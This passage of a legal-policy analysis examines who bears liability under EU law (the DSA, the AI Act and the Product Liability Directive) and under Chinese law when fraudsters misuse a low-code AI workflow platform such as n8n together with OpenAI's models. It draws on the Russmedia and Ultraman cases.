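The payroll workflow is harder to classify because it only sends messages. Email services can qualify as conduits, which get stronger protection than hosts. A conduit must not initiate the transmission, choose who receives it or alter its content, but it keeps its exemption from liability if it learns that a message is illegal. Gmail could therefore have a good defence for delivering the scam even after a complaint, although a court could order it to stop.

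n8n is partly a host and partly something like a conduit. It stores the workflow and the run data, and it passes each message on to Gmail. If a victim's bank sent n8n proof of the fraud, n8n would have to disable the workflow to keep a host's exemption, but not a conduit's. Hosting seems the better description, because the customer asks n8n to keep the workflow and run it every morning. n8n could reply that a prompt for a friendly sales pitch is not illegal. But the DSA's definition of illegal content includes information that is illegal in relation to an activity, such as selling software that does not exist.

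Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), hosts that spread customers' material to the public are "online platforms" and have extra duties, such as suspending people who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Email does not count as public distribution, because the sender chooses a limited number of addresses. A webhook page that anyone can open might count, but the DSA excludes cloud and web-hosting services for which public distribution is a minor feature. n8n's public template library looks more like an online platform.

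If the customer runs n8n on a rented server, the host is the company that rents it out.

Model output fits the categories least well. The exemptions protect a company from liability for information its customers provide, but not for its own, and the customer did not write the payroll email. OpenAI could argue that its model only processed the customer's prompt, but that argument is more convincing for a translation than for an email with invented testimonials.

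Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between Search and Platform* that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' inputs and the custom versions of ChatGPT they build. This is plausible for the stored material, but it does not follow that the exemption covers text that ChatGPT generates. The argument also fits a workflow's API calls less well, because OpenAI keeps its default abuse-monitoring logs for its own purposes, not at the customer's request. The law professor Joan Barata doubted that ChatGPT fits any of the three categories, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*.

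On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a class of service that has the strictest duties under the DSA. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* reports that ChatGPT is the first generative AI service subject to these rules, and that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions to remain open until the Commission has supervised the service for some months. The designation concerns ChatGPT, so it does not settle how to classify a model that n8n accesses through OpenAI's API.

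### Personal data and the Russmedia judgment

Data-protection law can require a company to check material before anyone complains. In 2018 an unknown person posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but another court overturned the award on the ground that Russmedia was only a host.

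The EU's highest court ruled on the case in December 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Data protection* (2025), a press release on the judgment, Russmedia was a "controller" of the personal data in the advertisement, meaning that it shared responsibility for how and why the data appeared. A marketplace in that position must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. It must then check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent, and otherwise refuse the advertisement unless another legal exception applies. It cannot use the hosting exemption to avoid these duties.

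The main question for a workflow platform is whether it is a data controller. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, explains that Russmedia published the advertisements partly for its own commercial purposes. Its terms let it copy, modify and pass on customers' content, and it allowed anonymous advertisements. Woods notes that many other services have similar features, and that the court did not make clear how many of them a service must have to count as a controller.

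If n8n only serves a customer's webhook page without using the content itself, it probably has less responsibility than Russmedia did. A template library that n8n promotes to attract customers would be closer to the Russmedia case. The judgment concerned sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, so it would cover a webhook page that made the same false claim about a woman, but not a fake OneDrive folder.

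The judgment is also in tension with the ban on general monitoring, because a company may have to scan every advertisement to find the sensitive ones. The court held that such checks are not general monitoring, but Woods points out that it did not explain why. Bird & Bird's *CJEU's Russmedia decision* questions whether the checks are practical for small companies and for platforms with many advertisements.

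### Who becomes the provider under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties mainly by role. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes model providers such as OpenAI from system providers, who supply a finished AI system, and deployers, who use it.

These roles are hard to apply when a customer assembles an agent from a platform's blocks, and the Act has no specific rule for that case. A company that builds an AI system under its own name for its own use also counts as a system provider. The payroll firm could therefore be both the provider and the deployer of its agent. Alternatively, n8n may have provided a general-purpose AI system that the firm merely configured.

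The answer matters little for a sales email, because most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. It would matter much more if the firm rebuilt the workflow to rank job applicants, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Under Article 25, anyone who changes an AI system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. If n8n was the original provider, it would lose that role but have to give the firm technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing.

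n8n could avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in its terms might thus leave the firm with a provider's duties and no documents from n8n. But such a sentence would not necessarily keep n8n's own product out of the high-risk category. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a mere disclaimer is not enough if a general-purpose system's other materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. A ready-made template for screening CVs would be a problem for n8n.

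Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers of models, tools and components on the information and technical access it needs. Free and open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models. n8n publishes its code under a licence that restricts commercial use, so it may not qualify for the exemption.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) rewrote these parts of Article 25 and added fines for breaching them. It also postponed these and the other high-risk duties because technical standards were late. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

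### Deliberate misuse under the AI Act

Even after those dates, the AI Act will impose few duties on fraudsters. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions and monitor the system, but a workflow that emails restaurants is not high-risk. The Act also bans AI systems that use purposefully deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, and the dating-app studio might have broken that rule. But fraudsters are already breaking criminal law, so another prohibition may not deter them much.

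The Act's strongest duties concerning misuse apply to providers of the most capable models, who must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice lists four such risks they must always consider, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Gardhouse and colleagues think the code's safeguards work best against a single harmful request, and much less well when the harm comes from a long sequence of actions. For a low-code workflow, the Act therefore requires most of OpenAI, which may see only an ordinary sales pitch, and much less of n8n, which holds the sequence of actions.

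A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 divides responsibility for misuse more directly. It covers AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to create such material. It also does so if such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by deliberately using the system to create such material.

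The Omnibus suggests safeguards such as filters, refusal training, abuse detection and a way to report problems. A provider that keeps control of the system, for example by running it on its own platform, may also have to track misuse. The Omnibus allows for the fact that an open-source developer cannot track misuse of copies on other people's computers.

A similar rule for fraud would be harder to enforce. A filter can often recognise an intimate image from the image itself, though it may be unable to determine whether the person consented. The payroll email looks the same whether or not the software exists. The rule would work much better for imitation login pages, which a provider can foresee and compare with the originals.

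### Defective software and the criminal's part in the harm

Victims may be able to claim compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and treats software as a product even if customers use it over the internet. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

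Under Article 13 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defective product. The directive's example is someone exploiting a security vulnerability. Suppose an attacker uses a flaw in n8n to take over a florist's workflow and send malware that destroys the family photographs on a retired teacher's laptop. If the flaw made n8n's software defective, n8n could not reduce what it owed the teacher by blaming the attacker. It would have a better defence if the florist ran the software on her own server and had not installed an available fix.

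The payroll scam is different because n8n's software worked as intended. A victim would have to argue that the public is entitled to expect a workflow platform to stop fraud, and courts have not yet tested that argument under the new rules. The criminal's act would then matter a great deal, because without a defect the victim has no claim against n8n.

The restaurants would have to rely on national law, because only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. The directive covers injury, damage to personal property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses, such as a payment for software that does not exist. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make some claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

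The directive therefore protects people better against security flaws and hijacking than against deliberate misuse. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so someone harmed by a flaw in a volunteer project may have nobody to sue.

### China's duties for each role

China regulates misuse more directly. Its rules on "deep synthesis" (technology that generates or edits text, images, sound and other content) took effect in January 2023 and assign duties to three roles. If the payroll workflow ran on a Chinese platform, these roles would apply roughly as follows.

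| Role | In the payroll example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Service provider | The platform that offers AI writing to the firm | Verify users' real identities, review prompts and results, have measures against telecom fraud, keep logs, and act against offenders and report illegal content |
| Technical supporter | The company that supplies the model to the platform | Manage training data, review algorithms regularly, and assess the security of tools that edit faces or voices |
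| User | The payroll firm | Not make or spread illegal content, and not remove labels that identify AI content |

A company can have more than one role. Under separate Chinese rules from 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public through an API also counts as a service provider, so the model company may have to monitor content too.

These rules fill some of the gaps in European law. The platform has to review what users enter and what the model produces, rather than wait for a precise complaint. It also has to know who its customers are before letting them publish anything. The phisher with 570 LearnWorlds trials would have had difficulty meeting that requirement unless he could use other people's identities.

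Identity checks and content reviews seriously harm privacy and free expression. China's definition of illegal content includes political speech, so measures that could expose a swindler can also expose a critic of the government. Even if a country used them only to prevent fraud, companies would still read large amounts of innocent material.

It is also unclear how well the rules work, because a company can review content as required and still fail to recognise an attack. Unit 42 mentions no action by DeepSeek, a Chinese company, against the operator in Zhuhai, though DeepSeek may have acted without telling anyone.

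### The Ultraman decision

A Chinese copyright case is closer to the problem of shared templates. A platform in Hangzhou let users train add-ons, small files that adapt an image model to draw a particular character or style. Users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and shared the add-ons they trained, which let other people generate new pictures of him. The character's Chinese licensee sued the platform.

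The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against the platform in 2024, and the city's intermediate court upheld the decision that December. The court found that the platform had contributed to its users' infringement, although it had not copied Ultraman itself. The platform should have known about the infringement and did not take reasonable measures against it. The character was famous, and the platform displayed the infringing material prominently and made money from the service. It had to pay 30,000 yuan, or roughly $4,000.

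"Should have known" is a lower standard than the intent the US Supreme Court required in *Cox*, and is closer to the DSA's test for compensation claims. If a court applied the Hangzhou reasoning to n8n's template library, n8n would probably not be liable for Khan's cold-email template, because honest firms use it too. A template called "Microsoft 365 login page" on the library's front page would be much harder to defend.

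The comparison does not extend to the payroll scam, because a false offer in a workflow is harder to recognise than Ultraman in a picture.

### Duties without control

Critics argue that laws often place duties on parties who cannot carry them out. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that nobody sees the whole AI supply chain, so making one party responsible for everything would punish it for things it neither knew about nor controlled.

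Gardhouse and colleagues note that American software companies have sometimes shifted the management of risks to end users who had little practical control over those risks. They also see the opposite problem in the AI Act, because deployers choose an agent's tools and permissions but have relatively light duties.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) criticises rules aimed at general-purpose models. The same model can write children's stories, legal documents and computer code, which carry different risks, so rules for the model as a whole tend to be broad but shallow. The paper recommends regulating particular uses and everything that contributes to the risk of each use. For phishing, this would mean looking at trial accounts, trusted domains and mail filters as well as the model.

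Reed and colleagues would have the law divide responsibility among the parties according to each one's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, with the regulated business that uses the AI still primarily responsible. Like IMDA's group, they mostly consider cases in which an honest user's agent misbehaves. When the user is a swindler, the other parties' ability to prevent harm matters more.

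Under their approach, OpenAI would not be to blame in the payroll scam for failing to discover that the software was imaginary. But n8n could be to blame for ignoring a bank's detailed report, and the mail service for ignoring thousands of complaints. The DSA already follows this approach in part, because a host's duty to act begins when it knows about a specific problem.

The drawback of basing responsibility on control is uncertainty. Control can shift from one party to another, and a small platform may not know what a court will expect of it until after harm has occurred. Fixed roles like those in China are easier to understand in advance, but they can leave a company with a duty it cannot fulfil.
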